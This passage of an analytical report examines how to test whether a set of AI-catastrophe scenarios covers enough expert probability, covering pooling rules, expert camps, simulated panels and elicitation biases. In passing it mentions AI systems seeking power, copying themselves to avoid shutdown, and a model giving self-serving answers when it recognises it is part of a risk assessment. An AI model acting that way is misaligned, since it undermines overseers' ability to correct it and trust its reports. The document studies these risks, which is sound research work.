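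Chains also help people find out where they disagree. Two experts who put the overall risk at 1% and 40% may learn from their six answers that they differ mostly about whether early failures would lead to effective regulation. A chain that covers only one route is still useful for this, as long as nobody concludes from it that the other routes are negligible.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI's models contain the same kind of exclusion in two places. The first is the choice of scenarios. A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack, and Murray and colleagues' example lists would produce 560 combinations. The team kept nine, preferring attacks that had been common in the past and removing those it considered unrealistic, such as amateur hackers attacking critical infrastructure. It checked its choices with cybersecurity experts but did not estimate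 the probability of the scenarios it left out.

This could be a problem for models of what AI might change, because AI could enable amateurs to carry out attacks that used to be beyond them. Murray and colleagues recognise that their selection favours familiar attacks, but argue that entirely new kinds probably account for a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. That may be right for cybercrime over a year, but a group planning for AI catastrophe over decades could not rely on it.

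The other exclusion comes from the structure of each model. Each model calculates risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success causes. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities for steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. An attack succeeds only if every tactic in the model succeeds. With eight tactics at 90% each, the attack would succeed 43% of the time.

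Because every step is necessary, experts only have to estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one has. Murray and colleagues point out that this leaves too few numbers for other calculations, such as the chance that any one tactic succeeds given that some other tactic has. The models therefore estimate the overall chance of success but do not provide a full joint distribution. They also cannot represent partial success, or a tactic that helps an attacker who could have managed without it.

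The models also lack an arrow between the probability of success and the number of attackers, although more people would probably attempt an attack that is more likely to work. Suppose there is an even chance of either 100 attempts that each have a 10% chance of success or 300 attempts that each have a 30% chance. The average number of successful attacks is 50, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of success gives only 40.

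According to the models, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and systems able to complete every task in the two chosen benchmarks would increase it further. None of the four factors was the main cause across all the scenarios. For the one model that both groups estimated, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and published them partly so that other experts could identify the ones they disagree with.

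### A map without expert numbers

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to map the wider debate about catastrophic risk from AI. Its 2022 report covers possible paths to human-level AI, how quickly capabilities might then improve, whether training could produce systems with goals of their own, how much safety research would help, and several ways humans could lose control.

The project's software could accept probabilities, but the team does not appear to have published a version with experts' estimates. Planners could use the map to look for developments that their scenarios omit, but they would still have to ask experts how probable those developments are.

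### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has come closest to eliciting a small network about AI catastrophe from several people. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remaining) by 2100, then named earlier events that would greatly change this probability. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions.

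The interviews also excluded some possibilities. Interviewees had to choose events they considered at least 10% likely, and most interviews followed a single path of steadily increasing risk. These rules help find useful warning signs, but they could omit an unlikely event that accounts for much of the danger.

Eight superforecasters, all of whom considered extinction from AI unlikely, spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. They later spent about 20 minutes each on a shorter list. The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their probability of extinction. For a question c and extinction U:

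VOI = P(c) × D[P(U given c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U given not c), P(U)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D[a, b] = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

The researchers divided the result by its highest possible value, which is what the forecaster would gain from learning for certain whether extinction will happen. In the fictitious AI example, the chance of catastrophe is 17% overall, 33% if leading systems pursue unintended goals (M) and 7% if they do not. Learning whether M is true would therefore be worth about 12% of the maximum.

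The real questions mostly scored lower. For the superforecasters, the most informative question, which scored 6.3%, was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without an effective response. The interview questions about events up to 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. For a separate group of 11 more worried experts, who on average gave extinction a 17% probability, the most informative question was whether aligned human-level AI would exist by 2070, which scored 14.7%. With so few participants, one person could determine a ranking.

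The most informative 2030 question for the superforecasters was whether AI systems would stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money. It scored 3.6%, largely because of one forecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% probability but thought it would raise the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Half of this person's probability of extinction (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, out of 0.001) was therefore in scenarios that most planners would discard as too unlikely.

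Value of information helps a group choose hypotheses, but it cannot replace a coverage calculation. A hypothesis that raises the risk in some combinations and lowers it equally in others may score close to zero even if it determines which combinations are dangerous.

### Asking about all sixteen combinations

In a follow-up survey, McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters about every combination of answers to four of the best-scoring questions. The questions were whether AI would stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money, whether pathogens capable of causing extinction would become feasible, whether AI would kill more than a million people without an effective response, and whether developers would have to shut down an expensive system because it sought power. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations, p(s), and the chance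 of extinction if that combination occurred, q(s). These are the two inputs to catastrophe coverage.

The forecasters estimated the whole joint distribution directly, so no arrows were needed. The survey form made sure the 16 probabilities added up to 100% and showed each forecaster the overall probability of extinction that their answers implied. The average forecaster would consider extinction 10.7 times as likely as before if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as likely if none did.

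The published results also show that an unlikely combination of events can account for a substantial share of the risk. The forecasters gave a 2.8% chance that both the pathogens and the million deaths would occur, and a 6.2% chance of extinction if they did, compared with 0.94% overall. This pair of events, whatever happened with the other two, therefore accounted for about 18% of their total probability of extinction (0.028 × 0.062 ÷ 0.0094). A planning group that left the pair out as improbable would have lost less than 3% of its ordinary coverage but almost a fifth of its catastrophe coverage.

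The forecasters' average probability of extinction had been 0.25% in the main survey. Two of the seven forecasters accounted for the increase, and one of those two went from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the intervening months, or thinking through the combinations, may have changed their minds.

They gave the task only to the superforecasters because they considered it too demanding for their busier experts. Asking experts directly about all 512 combinations of nine hypotheses would be impractical. A group could instead use a network to get probabilities for all the combinations, then ask experts directly about those whose probabilities depend most on missing arrows or necessary steps.

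## Combining experts who disagree

Suppose one expert is certain that A and B will both happen, and another is certain that neither will. If a planning group averages their marginal probabilities, A and B get 50% each. Treating A and B as independent then gives 25% to each of the four combinations, including A without B and B without A, which both experts consider impossible. Averaging the experts' joint distributions instead gives those two combinations 0%, and gives 50% each to both events happening and neither happening.

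The assumption of independence is only part of the problem. Each expert's marginals (100% and 100%, or 0% and 0%) allow just one joint distribution, but the averaged marginals allow A without B to have any probability from 0% to 50%. If the scenario set consists of "both" and "neither", its coverage is 100% for each expert. Coverage calculated from the averaged marginals is 50% if A and B are assumed to be independent, and can be anything from 0% to 100% if they are not.

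A group should therefore calculate coverage for each expert first and then average the results. SMIC follows the same order, finding a joint distribution for each expert before averaging the distributions. If an expert's answers give only a range for coverage, the group can average the lower limits and the upper limits separately.

The same applies to the probability of catastrophe. Suppose one expert gives a combination a probability of 50% and an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, while another gives it a probability of 10% and no chance of ending in catastrophe. Their products, p(s)q(s), are 40% and 0%, which average 20%. Averaging p(s) and q(s) first and then multiplying gives 12%.

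### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Averaging joint distributions is called linear pooling. Logarithmic pooling takes a geometric mean instead and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If expert i has weight wᵢ and the weights add up to 1, the two rules are:

linear: p(s) = Σ wᵢpᵢ(s)

logarithmic: p(s) = Π pᵢ(s)^wᵢ ÷ Σ Π pᵢ(t)^wᵢ, where the sum runs over all combinations t

Coverage is a sum of probabilities, and linear pooling preserves sums, so averaging the experts' coverage figures gives the same result as calculating coverage from their averaged joint distribution. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) cites a proof that linear pooling is the only rule that preserves sums in this way and leaves a unanimous opinion unchanged.

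Logarithmic pooling can give an excluded combination more probability than any expert did. Suppose the two experts at the start of this section become slightly less certain, so that each gives 97% to their favoured combination and 1% to each of the other three. Linear pooling gives A without B a probability of 1%, as both experts do, but logarithmic pooling gives it 4.6%. If even one expert gives a combination zero, logarithmic pooling does too. With the original, fully certain experts, every combination gets zero from at least one of them, so the formula is undefined.

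Logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether the group updates on new evidence before or after combining the experts' distributions. Suppose one expert gives F a probability of 90% and M a probability of 80% if F is true, while another gives 10% and 20%. F then happens. If the group updates each expert's distribution and then averages them, M has a probability of 50%. If it averages first and then updates, M has a probability of 74%, because updating the average gives more weight to the expert who expected F. With logarithmic pooling, M has a probability of 50% in either order.

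A pooling rule can preserve both sums and updating only if it always follows one expert. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that several statisticians respond to this problem by arguing that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and so need not behave like one. That is reasonable, but a coverage test adds up probabilities by definition, so linear pooling is the natural choice for it.

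A third rule, which *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016) also reviews, multiplies the experts' probabilities. This could make sense if each expert had separate evidence. But AI experts read many of the same papers, so multiplying would count the same evidence several times.

When experts use Bayesian networks, linear pooling can create links that none of them believes in. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, two experts agree that two events are independent. One gives both events 50%, and the other gives them 80% and 60%. In the averaged joint distribution, both events happen with probability 36.5%, slightly more than the 35.75% that independence would give, so the combined network needs an arrow between them.

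Averaging the networks' tables entry by entry is worse. In another of their examples, this gives two events a 30% chance of both happening if the arrow runs from the first to the second, and 33% if it runs the other way, although the experts' beliefs are the same. Averaging the joint distributions gives 36%. A group should calculate a full joint distribution from each expert's network before combining anything.

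Medians, like those in the 2020 survey of AI researchers, need not add up to 1, because the median for each combination can come from a different expert. If three experts are each certain of a different combination, for example, every median is zero. To get a figure less sensitive to extreme answers, a group can calculate each expert's coverage and take the median of the results.

### Coverage by camp

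An average can conceal that a scenario set works well for some experts and badly for others. Suppose the joint distribution in the fictitious AI example is the average of two equally large camps:

| Combination | In the set? | Worried camp | Sceptical camp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 110 | No | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 101 | No | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 011 | No | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
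| 100 | No | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 010 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 001 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 000 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Coverage | | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The scenario set easily passes a 70% coverage threshold for the sceptical camp but falls far short of it for the worried camp, and nobody in either camp thinks coverage is 60%.

If both camps accept the earlier values of q(s), catastrophe coverage is 41% for the worried camp and 65% for the sceptical one. These average 53%, but the pooled distribution gives 48%, as before. The pooled figure is lower because coverage is a share of the probability of catastrophe, and the worried camp contributes 71% of the pooled probability. A group that reports a single number should say whether it is the average or the pooled figure.

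Separate figures for each camp also help with choosing a fifth scenario. Both camps consider 101 the most probable excluded combination. Adding it would raise catastrophe coverage to 83% for the sceptical camp but only 58% for the worried one. Adding 110 instead would raise coverage above 70% for both.

Godet and colleagues recommend grouping experts by how similar their answers are or by the type of actor they represent, such as regulators or manufacturers. They argue that planners using the Delphi method should likewise bring out the different groups of answers, and don't need a median that everyone accepts. They also criticise the usual practice of asking only dissenters to justify themselves, which puts pressure on people whose opinions may be the most interesting.

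When planners sort experts into camps for a coverage test, they should compare whole joint distributions, because experts who agree on the overall risk can expect very different futures. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) makes a related point with an example about two professors, one of whom gives some probability to Richard Nixon being an extraterrestrial. Anyone who sees that answer will discount the professor's other opinions, but an analyst who looks only at the marginals of interest won't see it. Clustering software will divide almost any panel into camps, so planners should check that the camps remain when they leave out a few experts or questions.

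Another option is to leave the disagreement unresolved. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the field, includes methods that replace a single pooled probability with a set of probabilities. In the example, the group would report coverage of 40% to 80%. This range doesn't hide the disagreement, but it is less useful than the two separate figures because readers can't see from it which experts' futures the scenarios leave out.

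### An eight-week argument about AI risk

The best evidence on how sceptics and concerned experts differ about AI risk comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a report by the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 "concerned" domain experts. They read background material, debated online and in video calls, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk from AI by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

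The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
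| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Discussion did little to close the gap. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the gap persisted, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Researchers in other adversarial collaborations seem more willing to change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

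Forecasts for the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group that tests AI systems would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

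The camps disagreed more about longer-term questions: how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. They also started from different assumptions. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones.

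These four questions are good candidates for hypotheses in a scenario set, but a hypothesis that AI will outperform humans at most economically relevant work by 2100 would hardly separate the camps. The time horizon also matters, because concerned participants placed most of their probability of very bad outcomes before 2100, while sceptics spread theirs more evenly over 1,000 years. Scenarios that stop in 2100 could therefore include most of the bad futures concerned participants expect but only a small part of those sceptics expect.

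Pooling gives odd results when opinions are far apart. For two people who put the risk of existential catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%, linear pooling gives 10% and logarithmic pooling 1.7%. The first person contributes over 99% of the linearly pooled risk, so if a scenario set covered 30% of that person's probability of catastrophe and 90% of the other's, it would still cover 30% of the pooled risk.

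Forecasts of dates are also hard to combine. *LLM-Prior* (2025) recommends logarithmic pooling partly because it preserves log-concavity, a mathematical property of many single-peaked distributions, such as the bell curve. Preserving this property is convenient for calculation but hides a split between camps. Pooling two equally wide bell curves centred on 2045 and 2450 in this way produces a curve that peaks around 2248, a date neither camp favours.

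The collaboration cannot provide coverage figures for the two camps because it asked participants about each question separately. The institute acknowledges that the answers are presumably related and that it does not know how participants would react to several answers together. It also notes that people within each camp disagreed about which dangers were most likely, so a proper test might find more than two camps.

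### Who counts as an expert

In the fictitious example, average coverage depends on how many panel members belong to each camp. If a share w of them are worried, it is:

average coverage = 80% − 40% × w

The set reaches 70% if at most a quarter of the panel is worried, so whoever recruits the panel can decide whether the set passes without changing anyone's answers.

Recruiters cannot avoid this by inviting only people with the right qualifications, because opinions differ between kinds of expertise. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the results of the institute's earlier forecasting tournament on several threats to humanity. The median domain expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, the median superforecaster gave 1%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological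 risks and nuclear weapons. A panel recruited from people worried about loss of control may therefore also assign higher probabilities to scenarios about war or engineered pathogens.

The adversarial collaboration selected participants because they disagreed. This made sense for studying disagreement, but we can't infer from the gap between its camps and their even split how far apart AI experts are in general or how many belong to each side. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants, and others came from the effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common.

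Accuracy would be a better basis for choosing experts, if anyone could measure it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed whom to ask. Participants thought estimates from domain experts were the most valid, but few people know both a field such as biosecurity and how AI is developing. Skilled forecasters can do about as well on some questions, though it is unclear whether they could judge something like how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration will be settled by 2030, which will show which camp was better at short-term forecasts. The institute leaves open how much that should affect trust in either camp's forecasts for 2100.

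Experts sometimes disagree about definitions rather than probabilities. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on public debates about AI risk, separates disputes over definitions, facts, causes and morals. If two experts define "control" of AI differently, their answers concern different hypotheses, and no pooling rule can combine them sensibly. Planners should settle the wording before concluding that the experts fall into two camps.

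### Panels simulated by language models

Since experts are scarce, some researchers have used language models to simulate them. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, simulated five experts on Germany's energy transition. The prompts were written to make the experts argue and avoid agreeing too quickly, but required them to settle on one answer for each item. The simulated panel filled in a cross-impact matrix for 15 factors with three states each, which takes 1,890 scores. At one score a minute, a human panel would need more than 31 hours.

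This makes much larger studies affordable, but the study did not compare the matrix with one from human experts. The forced consensus also suits a coverage test poorly because it leaves a single set of scores, so planners cannot calculate coverage for each simulated expert or look for camps among them. They would have to recover the disagreements from transcripts of more than 250,000 words. It would be easier to have each simulated expert fill in a separate matrix.

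Even then, five characters played by one model are not five independent experts. If n experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent experts:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Five characters with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent experts. Using different models for different characters, an alternative suggested in the study, might lower the correlation, but models trained on much of the same text could still share blind spots.

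There is better evidence that simulated experts give coherent estimates than that they give usefully varied ones. Jackson and colleagues cite work on cybersecurity in which simulated experts' estimates were coherent and moved in plausible directions, though nobody has shown that the numbers are right. SaferAI found that they can also be far from human experts' estimates. Another study that Jackson and colleagues cite found that models favoured situations that appear often in their training data and that different models gave inconsistent answers. Inconsistent answers don't necessarily provide useful variety, because models can differ at random and still all overlook the same future.

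A bias toward familiar situations is a serious weakness when the goal is to find excluded combinations. Some respondents to the 2020 survey had unpublished scenarios in mind. A model would have had little opportunity to learn about these scenarios and might therefore assign them low probabilities. Jackson and colleagues do not report testing whether a simulated panel can identify combinations that human experts missed.

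They also warn of circularity when AI systems estimate the risks of AI. A model might recognise that it is part of a risk assessment and give answers that serve some other aim. This would be hard to detect for catastrophes, because there are no past cases to check the answers against. They would not rule out simulated experts, and note that models may match or exceed human forecasters on some tasks. But they want human oversight and much more validation.

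A planning group could still use models for work that human experts have no time for. Several models could each write the most plausible story they can for each of the 512 combinations, and human experts could then estimate the probabilities of the combinations they had dismissed too quickly. If the group also collects probabilities from the models, it should report them as a separate camp. A model can simulate a thousand experts in an afternoon, and averaging their answers with those of 20 people would give the people only 2% of the weight.

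## How the list of hypotheses shapes the answers

Panels of people or language models answer questions about hypotheses that someone else chose. In the fictitious AI example, nobody listed a war between the leading states. Recruiting more experts, repairing their contradictions or drawing a better network would not reveal the omission, because these steps only improve answers to questions the group thought to ask.

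Derbyshire objects to scenario probabilities in general because planners have to list all the possible outcomes before they can give any of them a probability, yet the future is open. Roponen and Salo concede that their method has the same requirement, but reply that calculating a probability for each outcome of a factor helps analysts check that those outcomes cover every possibility.

This is only a partial answer, because the check could show that "low" and "high" growth leave out "medium", but not that the group forgot a factor altogether. The other defence is that analysts can add factors later and keep the earlier judgements. That works only if experts would have given the same answers had they seen the longer list, and experiments since the 1970s suggest that a longer list often changes their answers.

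### The car that would not start

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that break a failure down into its possible causes, to estimate how likely a complex system is to fail. In a 1978 experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein showed college students a fault tree for a car that would not start. It had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a catch-all, "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each of the seven caused.

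Two other groups of students saw trees with three of the six branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the listed categories probably did not cover all possibilities. Students who heeded the warning should have moved the missing branches' share into the catch-all. The researchers later repeated part of the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

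| Who saw the short tree | Missing branches | Catch-all, full tree | Catch-all, short tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The figures for the full tree come from 93 other students and 13 other mechanics. In the first row, the missing branches had accounted for 39% of failures in the full tree, but the catch-all rose by only 6 percentage points when they were removed. The students gave the rest to the causes they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. A panel that did the same with AI threats would assign the planning group's scenarios probability that belonged to unlisted threats, and coverage would look better than it was.

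The mechanics moved 41% of the missing share into the catch-all, while the students who saw the same tree moved 16%. Slovic and colleagues considered the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh, though the mechanics still moved less than half of what they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by omissions but did not fully correct for them.

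A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a short tree thought the car less likely to fail at all. Leaving a threat off the list could therefore lower both a panel's estimate of the total probability of catastrophe and the share it assigns to unlisted threats.

"What it should have been" means only what would have matched the answers of people who saw the full tree. The experiment did not compare either group's answers with records of real breakdowns, so the people who saw the full tree may have been wrong too.

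Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for the low probability people give the catch-all. The first is availability, where people think something is more probable if examples come to mind easily. For example, *The Bayesian Sampler* recounts that people wrongly believe a word is more likely to begin with k than to have k as its third letter, because it is easier to search memory by first letters. The second is ambiguity, where people may file a missing cause under a visible heading. The third is credibility, where people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes.

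An expert who receives a list of threats from a planning group with a good reputation could reasonably assume that it includes the important ones. If the expert gave "other" a low probability because they trusted the group, that figure would not be independent evidence that the list was nearly complete.

### Naming the parts of a threat

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

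P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Replacing a description with a list of its parts, which psychologists call unpacking, usually increases its support. Suppose the listed threats have a support of 4 and "any other threat" has a support of 1, which gives it a probability of 20%. If the questionnaire instead asked about "a war between leading states, sabotage of shared infrastructure, or any other threat", the support might rise to 2 and the probability to 33%, even though both wordings cover the same futures.

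Professionals show the effect when they judge familiar cases. Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, sent descriptions of patients to Dutch general practitioners, and 86 replied. For three of the patients, some doctors judged the probability of two named diagnoses and "other", while the rest judged the same two diagnoses, three more, and "other". In all three cases, the three added diagnoses and "other" together received more probability than "other" did on the short list. It made no difference whether the doctors answered on a scale marked with numbers, words or both.

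Tversky and Koehler found that the effect was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. But the fault-tree experiment asked for frequencies, and participants' estimates for the catch-all were still far too low. Asking AI experts to imagine 100 futures and count those that end in each kind of catastrophe might therefore reduce the effect without eliminating it.

Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking can also lower a probability if the named parts are untypical of the whole. A group that illustrated "other threats" with a few far-fetched examples could therefore get a lower figure than if it had given none.

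Support theory also implies that the probabilities people give to a statement and its opposite will add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that the total is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. An expert asked how likely it is that the next catastrophe is on the list might say 70%, but say only 15% when asked how likely it is to be missing.

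### The pull towards equal shares

People who know little about a set of options tend to give each the same probability, and the number of options depends on the question's wording. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) compared two questions about the weather. One asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two options (it will or it won't) and draws answers towards 1/2. The other asked for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven options and draws answers towards 1/7.

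Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this partition dependence. They suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. A simple version of this idea, similar to the model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, is:

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w/n

Here n is the number of options, and w is the strength of the pull, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (equal shares regardless of what the person believes).

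The effect persists when people know something about the case. In another of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies, people learned that a company would offer jobs to 10 of 100 applicants and read part of a recommendation letter for one of them. Their median estimate of the probability that this applicant would get an offer was 40% when the wording suggested two options and 23% when it suggested many.

In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of these studies in 2024 with 603 Americans. The effect reappeared, though more weakly, in questions about the weather, a lacrosse league and the job applicant. They found no consistent support for it when people judged, or bet on, which of 30 large companies' shares would rise the most.

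Fox and Clemen found that the pull toward equal shares weakens as people learn more about a subject, but that it still affects leading experts in decision analysis. Knowledge may reduce it less on questions about advanced AI, where even specialists have little evidence. In the 2020 survey of AI researchers, respondents had six options, so equal shares would have been 16.7% each, close to the mean for each of the five named scenarios. Individual answers varied far too much for everyone to have been guessing, but a panel that knew nothing and gave equal shares would have put the five scenarios' coverage at 83%, above the usual 70% to 80% threshold.

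The list of hypotheses also affects answers to conditional questions. According to Fox and Levav's *Partition–Edit–Count*, people often answer these questions by dividing the possibilities into cases that seem interchangeable, crossing out those that the condition rules out, and counting what is left. An expert who does this with yes-or-no hypotheses will shift every conditional probability towards 50%, making the links between the hypotheses look weaker than the expert believes they are.

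The same pull can produce an unpacking effect. Suppose w is 10% and an expert believes that three mutually exclusive threats have a 2% chance each. A yes-or-no question has two options, so the answer for each threat would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%, or 20.4% for all three. The answer to a single question about whether any of them will occur would be 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 50% = 10.4%. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* gives a more detailed model in which people imagine a limited number of cases and combine them with a starting assumption of equal shares. The model predicts both the pull and an excess in the summed answers that grows with the number of named parts.

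Equal shares cannot explain all of the fault-tree results, though. If the students had ignored their beliefs and split the probability equally, the four categories that the short tree merged into its catch-all would have received a total of 57% (4/7) on the full tree, and the catch-all would have received 25% (1/4) on the short tree. The actual differences for the two groups of students were larger than this 32-point gap, at 33 and 38 percentage points. Fox and Clemen argue, conversely, that availability, ambiguity and people's guesses about what the researchers want cannot fully explain partition dependence. A coverage test probably has to deal with more than one bias.

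### A false gap can hide a real one

These biases distort a coverage test in opposite directions. Experts assign too little probability to unlisted threats because they underrate the catch-all category, but they assign too much to an unlikely combination if the questionnaire lists it separately.

Suppose experts divide the probability of catastrophe among eight options: the three scenarios in a group's set, four excluded combinations that the experts consider remote, and "other". The second column shows the answers they would give if they had thought carefully about everything, including threats the group had missed. The third column assumes that they give "other" half its probability in the second column, much as the mechanics did, and share the rest among the listed options in proportion to their second-column values. The last column adds a 30% pull towards equal shares.

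| | Careful belief | "Other" underrated | Pull added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three scenarios in the set | 60% | 73% | 62% |
| Four excluded combinations | 10% | 12% | 24% |
| Other | 30% | 15% | 14% |

The estimate of catastrophe coverage, 62%, is almost exactly right because the errors nearly cancel. But the answers would mislead the group about what to do next. The largest gap now seems to be in the four excluded combinations, so the group would write scenarios for them, even though most of the missing probability belongs to threats it hasn't identified yet.

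Something similar may have affected the survey in which seven superforecasters estimated all 16 combinations of four alarming events. The engineered pathogens and the million deaths caused by AI occur together in four of the combinations, so these futures would have received a quarter of the probability if all 16 had equal shares. The forecasters gave them 2.8%. A 5% pull toward equal shares would have contributed 1.25 percentage points, almost half of that 2.8%.

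A gap is more credible if it depends on hypotheses that experts consider likely. In the steel study, the marginal probabilities were 56%, 75% and 58%, and a pull towards 50% would have made all three too low. Correcting for a pull of 20% would raise them to 58%, 81% and 60%. Strong environmental pressure and strong competition would then have to coincide at least 41% of the time, and the planners' scenarios could cover at most 59% of the probability, down from 67%. This bias therefore cannot have created the gap that the steel study found. A gap deserves much more suspicion if it consists of several combinations that each received 1% or 2% on a long questionnaire.

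### Making room for "other"

A catch-all is necessary, but the fault-tree experiment shows that adding one and warning people that the list is incomplete is not enough. A coverage test also needs a different kind of catch-all from the one a list of threats needs. The combinations of yes-or-no hypotheses already include every future, so an "other" category would be empty. The group can instead add the hypothesis that "a development that is not on this list will matter as much as those that are". This splits every combination in two, as the war would, and only the half without such a development counts as covered.

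The form of the question still matters. Listing "other" as one of six options pulls the answer towards an equal share of 17%, while a yes-or-no question pulls it towards 50%. Putting each form to different experts would show how much the figure depends on the wording. The group could also estimate how much its panel underrates the catch-all by repeating the fault-tree experiment, removing a known threat from half of the questionnaires to see how much "other" rises. If the threat gets 20% and "other" 10% on the full list, "other" should get 30% on the short one. If "other" gets only 15%, the panel is giving it half of what it should.

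That ratio would be a rough guide at best, because experts may remember a well-known threat that is missing from the list but cannot remember one that nobody has described. Applying the mechanics' ratio to the 2020 survey would raise the median for "other" from 20% to about 41%. Nobody knows whether AI researchers underestimate a catch-all category as much as mechanics do, but the calculation shows roughly how large the error could be.

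### Asking before showing the list

Experts could name the developments they consider important before seeing the group's hypotheses. Research on doctors offers limited support for this. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses changed their minds significantly less often if the list included the diagnosis they probably favoured than if the researchers had removed it. But neither group differed significantly from doctors who saw no list, and most of the other differences were trends that fell short of significance.

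Interviews about AI risk suggest that open questions bring out different subjects. In the conditional-trees study, McCaslin and colleagues compared the topics of the questions from their interviews with those of AI questions on forecasting platforms.

| Topic | From interviews | On platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI progress | 36% | 48% |
| Society, politics and the economy | 24% | 33% |
| Alignment | 20% | 12% |
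| Harms from AI | 20% | 7% |

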